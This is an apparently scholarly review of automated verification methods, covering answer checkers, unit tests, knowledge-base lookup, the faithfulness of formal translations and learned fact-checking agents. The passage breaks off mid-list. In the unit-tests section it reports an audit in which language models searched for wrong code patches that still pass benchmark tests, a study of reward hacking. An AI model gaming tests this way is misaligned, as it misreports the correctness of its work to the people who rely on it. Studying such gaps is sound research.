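A direct string comparison would reject the answer because "0.5" and "1/2" have no characters in common. If the symbolic checker accepts the answer, the two expressions are guaranteed to be equal, but this doesn't guarantee that the model's reasoning or the answer key is correct.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how often real checkers accept correct answers written in a different form. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. A checker that rejects one of these rewrites must be producing a false negative, so no human judge has to confirm the error.

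| Checker | Accepted | Wrongly rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser: tidies both strings, then compares them | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Cascade: compares strings, then numbers within a tolerance, then symbolic forms | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify library, reading LaTeX (mathematical typesetting code) | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify library, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

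The cascade never rejected a correct answer that it processed, but it often failed to return a verdict. Error counts should separate these failures from rejections, because otherwise a program that crashes on every wrong answer would appear to have rejected them all.

Converting between fractions and decimals, as in the coin example, made the string normaliser reject 25.4% of correct answers and the plain-expression version of Math-Verify reject 19.1%. Both versions of Math-Verify also made more trivial errors, such as accepting the LaTeX code for 1/2 but rejecting the same code followed by a full stop. Spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the LaTeX version's failures. Most of these should be easy to fix, although earlier work had blamed such failures on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX.

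The range from 53.8% to 95.2% does not estimate accuracy on real answers, because models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often. Although Xin describes the inputs as identical, the audit scored each checker only on the forms it was judged to cover, so the four totals are based on different sets of inputs. Leaving out the 2,000 artificial reference answers lowered the string normaliser's score to 87.8%, slightly below the cascade's 88.3%.

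A fixed procedure repeats its verdict only if the settings and software versions also stay the same. The two versions of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, although they come from the same library.

Gupta and Joshi report results from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which measured checkers' errors on answers written by models. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. A language model acting as the checker had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. On this evidence, the rule-based checker is much safer for anyone who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers.

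Some sources, including a diagram by Cai and colleagues, give a much higher false-negative rate for rule-based checkers, about 38%. This figure comes from an audit in which 38.5% of the answers a checker had rejected were correct. It is therefore a share of rejected answers, not a share of correct answers like the 10.4% figure. The same checker could produce both. If 850 of 1,000 answers are correct, a checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives rejects about 88 correct answers and all 150 wrong ones, so about 37% of its rejections are mistakes.

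Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct. The checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers on average in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions, where a correct answer can take many more forms.

No false positives on one test set doesn't mean that a checker is sound. Xin's cascade treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. For a reference answer of 10,000, it therefore accepts 10,001, since

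|10,001 − 10,000| / 10,000 = 0.0001.

The procedure rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. A benchmark with only reference answers below 10,000 would not show this difference.

### Unit tests

Programmers usually check a program with unit tests, each of which runs it on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing the tests guarantees correct output only on the tested inputs. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the tests require that [3, 1, 2] become [1, 2, 3] and that an empty list stay empty. A program that deletes duplicates before sorting passes both tests, but it turns [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2].

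In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for such gaps in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must write patches (changes to the code) for real bug reports. In 11 of 49 sampled tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. The first version of the paper reported about 28.5%, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat. The revised figure is lower because the tests for three of the original 14 tasks turned out to accept only the true fix.

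A language model searching for wrong patches that would pass found at least one on 22.4% of tasks, and a stronger model did so on 57.8% of the same tasks. These figures aren't the share of ordinary passing patches that are wrong. Some of the patches found may also be valid alternatives, even though they behave differently from the reference. Counting only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report lowers the figures to 8.2% and 21.8%. The sample covered only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

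Rajan also examined patches that models had submitted in the ordinary way to DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Model reviewers confirmed that 12 of the 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong. This rate is a lower bound, and no person labelled the cases, but it suggests that weak tests do much less harm when nothing is searching for their weaknesses. It does not show what happens when training rewards that search.

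Unit tests can also reject correct programs. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least 59.4% of which had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require an exact error message that the bug report never mentioned. Adding more tests closes some gaps but can also add requirements of this kind. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block wrong patches, 61.9% of the extra tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix.

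### Knowledge-base lookup

A knowledge base stores facts in a regular form, often as a subject, a relation and an object, as in (*Philosophical Explanations*, year of publication, 1981). A lookup compares the claim with the stored object, so a match guarantees only that the knowledge base records the fact.

A missing record is harder to interpret. Let *K* be the set of recorded facts and *T* the set of true ones. If all the records are correct, then *K* ⊆ *T*, and anything the program finds is true. But failing to find a claim shows only that it is not in *K*. Concluding that it is false also requires *T* ⊆ *K* for claims of that kind. This is the *closed-world assumption*. It is reasonable for a company's payroll, which lists everyone the company pays, but not for an encyclopedia, which leaves out most people's siblings. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing record means "unknown".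 Lenat and Marcus likewise distinguish being unable to conclude *P* from being able to conclude that *P* is false.

A lookup can refute some claims even if the database is incomplete. A book has only one year of first publication, so a correct record of 1981 rules out 1988, but a person can have several brothers, so a record of one doesn't rule out another.

FactKG, a benchmark of 108,675 claims, shows how much trouble missing facts can cause. Each claim comes with nearby records from DBpedia, a large public knowledge base, and the system must label it as supported or refuted. FactKG has no third label for cases without enough information, unlike FEVER, an older fact-checking benchmark. *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) compared several methods on FactKG.

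| Method | Accuracy on all claims | Accuracy on negated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using 29 hand-made features | 66.5% | 41.1% |
| Graph neural network | 69.6% | 50.6% |
| BERT, reading the claim and the records as text | 92.7% | 91.7% |

A graph neural network passes information along the links between entities. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that it does badly on negation because it receives only the links that exist and has no natural way to represent a missing one. BERT, a small language model from 2018, can compare the word "not" with the records directly.

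None of these methods is a plain lookup. Even the feature-based classifier, which the paper calls symbolic, learned from labelled examples how to weigh features such as the number of links. Its score of 41.1% therefore doesn't show how well a written rule for negation would perform. BERT's score of 91.7% doesn't show that missing facts are false, because BERT trained on labels that treat every claim as either supported or refuted and may have learned the benchmark's convention for missing facts. The records were useful. On a sample of 300 claims, GPT-4.1-mini was right 74.7% of the time from memory and 84.0% of the time when given the records.

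### Truths that no procedure reaches

Some limits would remain even if every program and record were perfect. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no sound system of arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth, as long as a program can list the system's axioms.

This follows from Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program *P*, whether *P* eventually stops. Arithmetic can express both "*P* stops" and "*P* never stops", and exactly one of these is true. Suppose a sound system proved every arithmetical truth. A program could then list the system's proofs until it reached a proof of one of the two statements. It could therefore determine whether any given *P* stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. So some arithmetical truth must lack a proof in the system. Adding that truth as an axiom gives a larger system that still leaves some other arithmetical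 truth unproved.

The theorem limits completeness, not soundness, so it is no reason to doubt a proof that a kernel has accepted. A learned verifier that accepted only true statements of arithmetic would have the same limit. A trained network is a program, so another program could list the statements it accepts and use them as axioms, and the theorem would apply to the resulting system. Learning can help a system find more proofs or guess at what it cannot prove, but the guesses are not guaranteed to be true.

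A theorem prover usually runs out of time long before incompleteness matters. Kambhampati and colleagues note that inference in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is only *semi-decidable*. If a statement follows from the axioms, a systematic search will eventually find a proof, but if it doesn't follow, the search may never end. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc's general theorem prover, which it used as a last resort, timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the developers turned it off. Cyc instead relies on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on a narrower type of problem.

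Most claims that people want to check, such as that Nozick's argument first appeared in 1981, can't be derived from mathematical axioms. A program can derive the date from a copyright note and the rule that such notes give the year of first publication, but either premise may be wrong. Lenat and Marcus count very few things as true without exception. Their examples include spellings, sums of integers and the rules of chess, though chess gained a new rule in 2014. For nearly everything else, a formal derivation usefully shows exactly which premises the conclusion depends on, but people still have to check whether those premises are true.

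### Errors in the rule and errors in the choice of rule

A checker is not working as specified if it should ignore punctuation but rejects "1/2.", or if it crashes on an answer it should be able to read. Programmers can often find such errors without asking what the check is for. Xin generated the test cases by machine. Correcting an error once fixes it for every later answer.

The cascade that accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000 follows its rule exactly, but its designer chose a relative tolerance, which suits a measured length and not a count of objects. The test suite that passes the faulty sorting program and the lookup that finds no record of a brother also work as written. The mistake is to conclude that the program is correct because it passes those tests, or that a person has no brother because none is recorded.

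Rejecting "0.5" when the key is "1/2" could be either kind of error. If the developers meant the checker to compare values, it has a bug. If they meant it to compare strings, it works as intended, but they chose the wrong rule for a question about a coin. Comparing values isn't always right either. If the exercise is "write 0.5 as a fraction", a checker that accepts any equal number will wrongly accept "0.5". Cai and colleagues give the rejection of 12/36 when the key has 1/3 as an example of a false negative, but that rejection is correct if the question was "simplify 12/36".

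Whether a wrong rejection counts as an error therefore depends on what the rule's designer meant it to do. The string normaliser rejected every unreduced fraction in the audit, but Xin didn't count these rejections as errors because the normaliser isn't designed to handle such fractions. Xin calls these classifications a judgement and published them so that others could contest them. A student whose correct answer is rejected gets no marks under either classification.

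Careful engineering can make errors in implementing a rule rare, and a proof kernel is the best example. It is much less effective against errors in choosing the rule, because a program can follow the wrong rule perfectly without any visible fault. Finding these errors requires comparing the program's verdicts with a standard outside the rule, and the number found depends on how thorough the search is. Two models searched the same tests for gaps in Rajan's 49 tasks. Repairing the 11 tasks where the weaker model found gaps would have left at least 17 others with gaps that only the stronger model found.

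## From a sentence to a formal statement

Translating an ordinary sentence into logic also means choosing a rule. A badly translated formal statement can still compile and have a valid proof, even though it means something different from the original sentence. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) calls this possible difference in meaning the *faithfulness gap*.

### True, proved and empty

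Suppose a problem concerns a repeating sequence *W* and its smallest period *N*, the smallest positive number of steps after which *W* repeats. For 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, … the smallest period is 3. A translator might write this as three hypotheses:

- *N* > 0.
- *W*(*n* + *N*) = *W*(*n*) for every *n*.
- No whole number *M* < *N* is a period of *W*.

The last hypothesis also covers *M* = 0, which is easy to miss. Since *W*(*n* + 0) = *W*(*n*), zero is a period of every sequence, and it is smaller than *N*. No sequence can therefore satisfy all three hypotheses.

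A statement of the form "if these hypotheses hold, then *C*" is true whenever the hypotheses can't hold, whatever *C* is. Logicians call such a statement *vacuous*. A proof kernel would correctly accept both a proof that *N* = 7 and a proof that *N* = 8, because each conclusion follows from the hypotheses. Requiring 0 < *M* < *N* fixes the translation. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for testing theorem provers.

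A formal statement can also require too little. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification for a sorting program that requires the output to be in increasing order but not to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof of that covers every possible input, unlike a unit test. Amster and colleagues also cite a benchmark for verified programs whose makers reviewed the specifications and found that roughly 10% required too little and about another 17% were poor translations of the task.

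The effect of a dropped hypothesis is harder to judge, even for people who audit translations. Dropping one makes a theorem stronger, so it may become false, but it may also stay true. One of Ammanamanchi and colleagues' examples is a textbook exercise about a linear map *T* on a finite-dimensional vector space *V*, which asks for a subspace *U* that shares only the zero vector with the null space of *T* and that *T* maps onto its whole range. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The theorem is true without that condition, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it is needed. With the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses freely, every subspace of *V* has a complement, whatever the dimension, and any complement of the null space will serve as *U*. The Lean version is therefore not a literal translation but a more general theorem, and a proof of it would also solve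 the exercise.

### Why the formal system can't check the translation

Lean can compare two formal statements by trying to prove that each implies the other, but it can't compare a formal statement with the sentence it translates, because the sentence isn't formal. Somebody could translate the sentence a second time and compare the two translations, but the second would need checking too.

Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of faithfulness shows where the outside judgement comes in. For a given sentence, they imagine a probability distribution over all the formal statements *I* that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing it. A candidate *F* is ε-faithful if

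Pr[𝒯 ⊢ *F* ↔ *I*] ≥ 1 − ε,

where 𝒯 ⊢ means "the background theory 𝒯 proves". Everything inside the brackets is formal. What competent mathematicians would accept is a fact about people, and nobody can write that distribution down.

The definition is also too broad. If 𝒯 proves two theorems, it also proves that they are equivalent, since each follows from 𝒯. By this standard, "1 + 1 = 2" is a correct formalization of "there are infinitely many primes". Checking for provable equivalence can catch a false translation of a theorem, but not a translation that states a different theorem.

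Fixed procedures are useful, but they catch only some mistakes. If a program proves that the hypotheses contradict each other, or finds numbers for which the statement fails, either the translation or the original sentence contains a mistake. If it finds neither, the translation may still be wrong.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran checks of this kind on five benchmarks for theorem provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. The checkers are fixed programs written in Lean. Some look for defects such as a counterexample, contradictory hypotheses or an unproved axiom, and others look for risky arithmetic. Lean gives every operation a value, so 2/0 = 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. A formula such as (*n* − 1) + 1 = *n* therefore fails at *n* = 0, where the left side is 1. For each division, a checker tries to prove that the divisor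 can't be zero and reports the statement if the proof fails.

The audit covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks, including seven of miniF2F. It produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which come with a certificate that a machine can check. Neither figure is an error rate, because the audit counted a defect again in each version that had it, and one statement can trigger several checkers. ProverBench had 208 of the 398 certified findings, and the checkers reported 199 unsound axioms there. FormalMath, by far the largest benchmark, had 141 certified findings in 5,560 problems.

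These certified defects are probably a small share of the real ones. The original ProofNet had five certified defects in 371 problems, but a separate audit of meaning classed 204 of 367 statements in the same benchmark as incorrect. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) used the labels from that audit.

Language models can look for errors of meaning directly, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using such models for screening and leaving the final decision to people.

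Defects in formal statements distort provers' scores in both directions. In one test, two provers solved none of 20 statements with certified defects. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Weakened statements raise scores instead. The theorem-proving system Aristotle found a trivial proof for a problem of Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public database, because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference before then.

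### Translating back into English

If a model reads "sort a list" before a specification, the phrase may bias it toward reading the specification as one for sorting. Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, is designed to prevent this by splitting the work between two language model calls.

1. One model receives the formal text and describes in plain English what it guarantees. It doesn't receive the original requirement.
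2. Another model receives the requirement and the description, but not the formal text, and decides whether they express the same guarantee.

In one run, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array. The formal contract kept the elements from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. The first model described this as all elements except the last, and the second detected that the contract removed the element from the wrong end.

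Both steps are learned. Fixed procedures helped only to build the test set, which has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text. The formal texts are program contracts in the language Dafny and theorem statements in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Most of the unfaithful pairs come from damaging the formal half of a correct pair, for example by negating the theorem. A judge could do well on such pairs just by noticing signs of editing, so Amster and colleagues added 1,029 harmless rewrites, such as replacing *P* with ¬¬*P*. In Dafny and Lean, a prover confirmed that each rewrite preserved the meaning. Dafny's verifier passed all 182 of the defective Dafny examples.

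The score is macro recall, which averages the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs rejected. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares requirement and formal text | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
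| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

claimcheck beats the direct judge by 8.2 to 9.8 points. Some of this comes from better instructions, since its lead over a direct judge with the same list is 4.2 to 6.0 points.

Most of that lead comes from rejecting fewer faithful statements. On Lean, claimcheck rejected 88.4% of unfaithful statements, while the direct judge with the list rejected 95.9%, so claimcheck let through nearly three times as many. The simpler method is therefore the better choice for anyone who mainly wants to avoid false positives in Lean.

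Hiding the requirement from the first model does matter. When that model was given the requirement, the share of unfaithful pairs rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. But the whole arrangement may matter less as judges improve. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, claimcheck scored within a point of the direct judge with the list in every language. That comparison may understate the gain from claimcheck, because it used a version whose judge also saw the formal text, and that version had done worse in the main experiment.

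### Comparing consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh test a translation by checking what it implies. Suppose the sentence is "every bounded increasing sequence converges" and the formal version omits "bounded". The formal version then implies that 1, 2, 3, … converges, but the original sentence does not. A statement like this, which distinguishes the right translation from a wrong one, is a *semantic probe*.

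1. A mechanical procedure damages the sentence in a chosen way, for example by dropping a hypothesis or swapping "for every" and "there exists".
2. A language model writes probes that follow from the original but not from the damaged version, or the reverse.
3. A model translates the probes into Lean, and the compiler discards those that are not well formed.
4. Lean spends up to 30 seconds on each probe, trying to settle whether the candidate statement implies it.
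5. A formula combines the mismatches into a score, which leads to acceptance, rejection or review by a person.

If each probe independently exposes a given error with probability α, then *k* probes all miss it with probability (1 − α)^*k*, which is at most e^(−α*k*). To keep this below δ, it is enough to use

*k* ≥ (1/α) ln(1/δ)

probes. For the hardest type of error, Mohammad and Sheikh estimate α at about 0.31, so 15 probes would catch it 99% of the time. The calculation assumes that Lean settles every probe, whereas its search gave no answer on about 7% of those it should have managed. It also takes the probes' own translations for granted, and a language model wrote those.

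They report catching 89.6% of unfaithful statements, compared with 63.3% for a language-model judge, while wrongly flagging 3.0% of faithful ones. But they inserted the errors in this test set themselves, and the probes target the same types of error. They also report that type-checking alone caught 41.2%, which is hard to reconcile with their description of these errors as leaving a statement well typed.

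This method has the same problem as provable equivalence, since a prover with unlimited time would derive every provable probe from any candidate. The method still works because some probes are false, like the one about 1, 2, 3, …, and because 30 seconds is only enough for short derivations.

### Round trips through Texas law

Outside mathematics, people often want to turn written rules into logic so that a program can apply them. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) does this with 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code.

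1. A language model translates a rule into a formula, using a vocabulary of predicates prepared for that area of law.
2. The model translates the formula back into English without access to the rule.
3. The model translates this English text into a second formula.
4. A solver, which is a fixed procedure, looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the process stops.
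5. Otherwise, a model compares all four texts and names the earliest faulty translation. The system redoes that step and the later ones, up to three times.

Before any repair, the two formulas were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the code. With Claude Opus 4.6 doing all the language work, repair raised this to 85.3% for traffic rules and 85.7% for wildlife rules. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step, and identified the first translation as the source of the error 83% of the time for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. When Claude located the faulty step and GPT-5.2 did the rest of the language work, equivalence reached 90.7% for traffic rules and 94.7% for wildlife rules.

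These percentages measure agreement between two formulas, which can agree even when both misstate the law. Suppose a rule allows passing on the right only if the road is clear and wide enough, and the first formula omits the width. The English description of that formula will omit it too, and so will the second formula. The solver will correctly find the two formulas equivalent. Even a completely wrong first formula would pass if it were easy to describe. Once the first formula exists, the system checks the rule again only if the two formulas disagree.

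Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness, so Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate small model to compare each rule with its English description. Across their experiments with repair, the model found a serious difference for 16.2% of the rules whose formulas agreed and 28.7% of the others. Agreement is therefore some evidence of faithfulness, perhaps because a complicated rule causes trouble at every step, but it is weak evidence for anyone who has to obey the rule. The small model's judgements are also noisy.

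### Adding fixed checks to learned ones

Mei and Douglas are formalizing the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a large reference work. Each statement goes through three kinds of check, any of which can block it.

- *Meaning*: one language model compares the Lean statement with the source directly, and two others do a back-translation like claimcheck's.
- *Numbers*: where possible, a fixed program evaluates the formula at sample points.
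- *Vacuity*: once a proof exists, a fixed program replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder *Q* and runs the same proof again.

If the proof still works, it never depended on what the conclusion was, probably because the hypotheses contradict each other. This test would catch the faulty definition of the smallest period, because a proof that derives *N* = 7 from the contradiction would also derive *Q*.

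Mei and Douglas added the test after a real case. The source lists certain complex zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics, in order of increasing absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by increasing real part. Some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to zero, so no complete list can begin with the smallest real part, and the hypotheses were impossible to satisfy. The statement still compiled and had a proof. Every language-model method in the comparison accepted it, and only the vacuity test caught the error.

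| Test set | Layered checks: accepted statements that were wrong | Layered checks: correct statements flagged | GPT-5.5 alone: accepted statements that were wrong | GPT-5.5 alone: correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own library | 4.8% | 45.1% | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation (graduate mathematics) | 1.9% | 38.4% | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics) | 9.2% | 14.7% | 14.8% | 8.0% |

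The layers let through fewer errors than any other method in the comparison, but they flagged up to 45% of the correct statements, each of which then has to be rechecked. Mei and Douglas developed the checks on their own library, so the other two rows are better evidence. However, the test sets in those rows had no finished proofs, so the placeholder test could not run on them.

The numerical check tests whether a statement is true, not whether it is faithful to its source. In Beyond Compilation, it flagged 41 statements labeled correct, and experts found real defects in all of them, mostly errors in the source. One source sentence claimed a bound for a whole class of functions, and the Lean version translated it exactly, but the function e^*z* is a counterexample to both. A check of meaning should accept this translation even though a reader who wants true theorems should reject it, so neither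 kind of check can replace the other.

Checking is harder in research mathematics because the statements are long and few people can read them. The Lean files in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) omit the proofs of the main theorems, since writing them would be a major project, so the placeholder test can't be used. The AI audit for this dataset instead gives a model the original paper and the Lean file together and asks it to look for errors, which is the direct comparison that claimcheck was designed to improve on.

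*The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with a Lean formalization written by AI agents, names vacuity as the most important failure that successful compilation can't rule out. The formalization at first assumed results from the literature, and if any of these had contradicted each other, Lean could have proved anything. Its human authors therefore had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying either to prove the conjecture in the next dimension up, which they believed to be out of reach, or to refute one of the assumptions. They then replaced assumptions one by one with Lean proofs. A proof removes the danger of a false assumption but shows only that the result is true as formalized, so they also read the main statements and a sample of the others themselves.

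### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematical proofs are in prose, and a language model can grade one without translating it. Such a grader can't mistranslate the proof, but it can't guarantee a correct verdict either, and Gupta and Joshi report that some model judges will approve an answer consisting of a single colon. Sending everything through Lean doesn't eliminate wrong approvals. In another study they cite, a system that translated answers into formal statements and then proved them had a precision of 84.5%, so about one approval in six was wrong even though a kernel had checked the proofs.

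Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, combine the two approaches to find the first wrong step in a proof.

1. A language model splits the proof into small steps and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each one.
2. A model picks out suspicious steps and writes down the claim each depends on.
3. A model translates the claim into Lean, and another check scores the translation for faithfulness.
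4. If the score is high enough, a model looks for a Lean proof of the claim, or of its negation if the claim looks false. Purely numerical claims go to a calculator program instead.
5. The system combines the evidence and names the first wrong step, or accepts the proof.

The faithfulness score is

*S* = √(*S*_prem · *S*_conc) · *S*_hol,

where the three parts rate the premises, the conclusion and the statement as a whole from 0 to 1. Because they are multiplied, a translation can't make up for a wrong conclusion with perfect premises. If *S*_prem is 1 and *S*_conc is 0.25, the total is at most 0.5. The formula is fixed, but a language model supplies the ratings.

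Small steps are necessary because a good prover can skip over a mistake. If a proof argues from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, Lean may prove *c* directly from *a* even though *b* doesn't follow from *a*.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style problems with proofs written by GPT-4o, an older model. A grader had to identify the first wrong step or recognise that there was none. GPT-5.4 was right 72.29% of the time when it read the proofs directly, and FaithSieve with the same model was right 81.43% of the time. With looser faithfulness thresholds, FaithSieve's accuracy fell to 70.86%. That is only five problems fewer than direct reading, but it suggests that Lean proofs of badly translated claims don't help. Splitting the proofs into small steps mattered even more, since accuracy without it was 60.86%.

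The system treats a failed search for a proof as inconclusive, since a true claim may be hard to prove. If no reliable evidence of an error turns up, a language model makes the final judgement from all the evidence. Lean can settle particular steps, but learned models select those steps, approve their formal translations and grade any steps Lean leaves unresolved.

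## Verification as a learned policy

For most claims about the world, no kernel can settle even one step. The checker has to decide what to look up, which pages to open and when to stop, and these choices largely determine the verdict. A *verification policy* is a rule for making these choices. Programmers can write one in code, describe one to a language model in a prompt, or train a model to follow one.

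### Scripted pipelines

Early pipelines left the model few choices. *FActScore* (2023) splits a long text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each make one point, and checks every one against reference material. In *DiVA*, Huang, Yang and Arase (2026) call this approach widely adopted. The sentence "Nozick, a Harvard philosopher, published *Philosophical Explanations* in 1988" would become separate claims about his job, the authorship and the year, so the wrong year would not count against the other two claims.

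Later pipelines used web search. FacTool and Factcheck-GPT have a language model write several questions about a claim, send them all to a search engine, and then judge the claim from the results. The model writes every query before it sees any results, so it can't use one result to choose the next query. It would check whether Nozick's chapter was a reprint only if one of its original questions asked about that. Another system, SAFE, writes its queries one at a time but always runs the same number of searches, even if the first one provides enough evidence to judge the claim.

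### Searching only when unsure

Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, let the model decide in each round whether to answer or search again. If *c* is the claim, *E* the evidence collected so far and *k* the knowledge stored in the model's weights, then

*f*(*c*, *E*, *k*) = a final answer if the model is confident, and a new query otherwise.

Each search result is added to *E*, and the model must answer once it reaches the search limit. *E* starts empty, so a confident model can answer without searching.

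On 559 claims from three datasets, FIRE with the small model GPT-4o-mini cost $0.14 in model fees and $0.20 in searches. Xie and colleagues report that, on average, it cut model costs 7.6-fold and search costs 16.5-fold relative to rival systems, with similar accuracy. SAFE, the cheapest rival, cost about three times as much as FIRE for the model and 15 times as much for searches. With the larger GPT-4o, the average savings were only about fivefold for both.

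Much of the saving is due to the model answering from memory. On one of the datasets, GPT-4o-mini judged most claims without searching. When Xie and colleagues removed the search tool, the model's F1 score for false claims fell on all three datasets, from 0.59 to 0.49, from 0.53 to 0.48 and from 0.70 to 0.63. F1 combines the share of false claims the system catches with the share of its "false" verdicts that are correct. GPT-4o did slightly better without search on two of the three datasets, which suggests that many of the claims were common knowledge. These savings are therefore weak evidence of what to expect on recent or obscure claims.

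A model that has often read a false date may be confident in it and never look it up. On the dataset used for tuning, forcing at least one search reduced the share of false claims that FIRE accepted from 26% to 22%. But it also raised the share of true claims rejected from 16% to 19% and nearly doubled the cost of searching. Xie and colleagues kept the search optional, which makes sense if both errors are equally bad. Someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting false claims might require a search.

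FIRE's policy consists of a prompt and a loop. The model's confidence estimates come from its training, but it was not trained to decide when to stop checking a claim.

### Training the judge but not the search

DiVA also uses a prompted search but adds a trained judge. Huang and colleagues illustrate it by asking who was US president in the year Citibank was founded, with "Barack Obama" as the proposed answer.

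1. The model searches a local copy of Wikipedia and finds that Citibank dates from 1812.
2. It searches the web for Obama's term of office and finds 2009 to 2017.
3. It compresses the run into these two facts and the conclusion that Obama can't have been president in 1812.
4. A trained scorer reads the question, the answer and the compressed run, and gives the answer a low score of 0.19.

The scorer learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one more factual than the other. If *f*⁺ is the score of the better answer and *f*⁻ the score of the worse one, the training loss is

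max(0, 0.1 − (*f*⁺ − *f*⁻)).

If the better answer scores 0.60 and the worse one 0.55, the loss is 0.05. The loss falls to zero once the better answer leads by 0.1. Training doesn't require rating how factual each answer is on an absolute scale.

The experiments nearly separate the effects of learning from those of search. The table gives the share of questions on which a verifier built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, ranked the most factual of three answers first.

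| | General questions, no search | General questions, search | Multi-step questions, no search | Multi-step questions, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 71.0% | 80.0% | 56.4% | 65.7% |
| Trained scorer | 72.2% | 88.4% | 62.5% | 79.9% |

On general questions, training the judge adds about one point without search and eight with it, so a better judge apparently helps little without evidence. However, the trained judge with search also uses compressed evidence. Without compression it scored 82.9% and 67.8%, only two or three points above the prompted judge with search, so a good part of its lead depends on compression. Huang and colleagues leave training the search to future work.

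### The choices OpenFC learns

*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two older ways to build a search agent. Developers can prompt a model with a hand-made routine or train it to imitate good searches. Reinforcement learning instead lets the agent try searches and rewards the successful ones.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, a paper from September 2026, apply both kinds of training to fact-checking. A single model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, chooses every step. Before step *t*, it sees the history

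*h*ₜ = (*c*, *s*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁),

where *c* is the claim with its date, each *s* is an earlier step, and each *o* is what came back from it. A step consists of some written reasoning and one of three actions:

- *Search* sends a query to Google and returns titles, snippets and addresses.
- *Visit* opens a page with a stated goal. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, reads the page and returns a summary of what bears on that goal.
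- *Answer* ends the run with a verdict and a short reason.

The verdict is "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". "Conflicting evidence" means credible sources disagree and nothing resolves the disagreement. "Not enough information" means the evidence found justifies none of the other three verdicts, and it doesn't imply that the claim is false.

The model may make up to 30 searches and page visits. A date filter removes pages published after the claim and pages whose date the software can't determine. A blocklist removes fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, along with the fact-checking sections of news sites, to keep the model from copying a professional verdict.

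### Learning from corrected runs

Qwen3-8B first learns by imitating examples from a larger search model, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, which works through claims from three datasets while GPT-5.1 supervises it step by step.

1. The search model takes its first step unsupervised, so that the supervision starts from a real search result.
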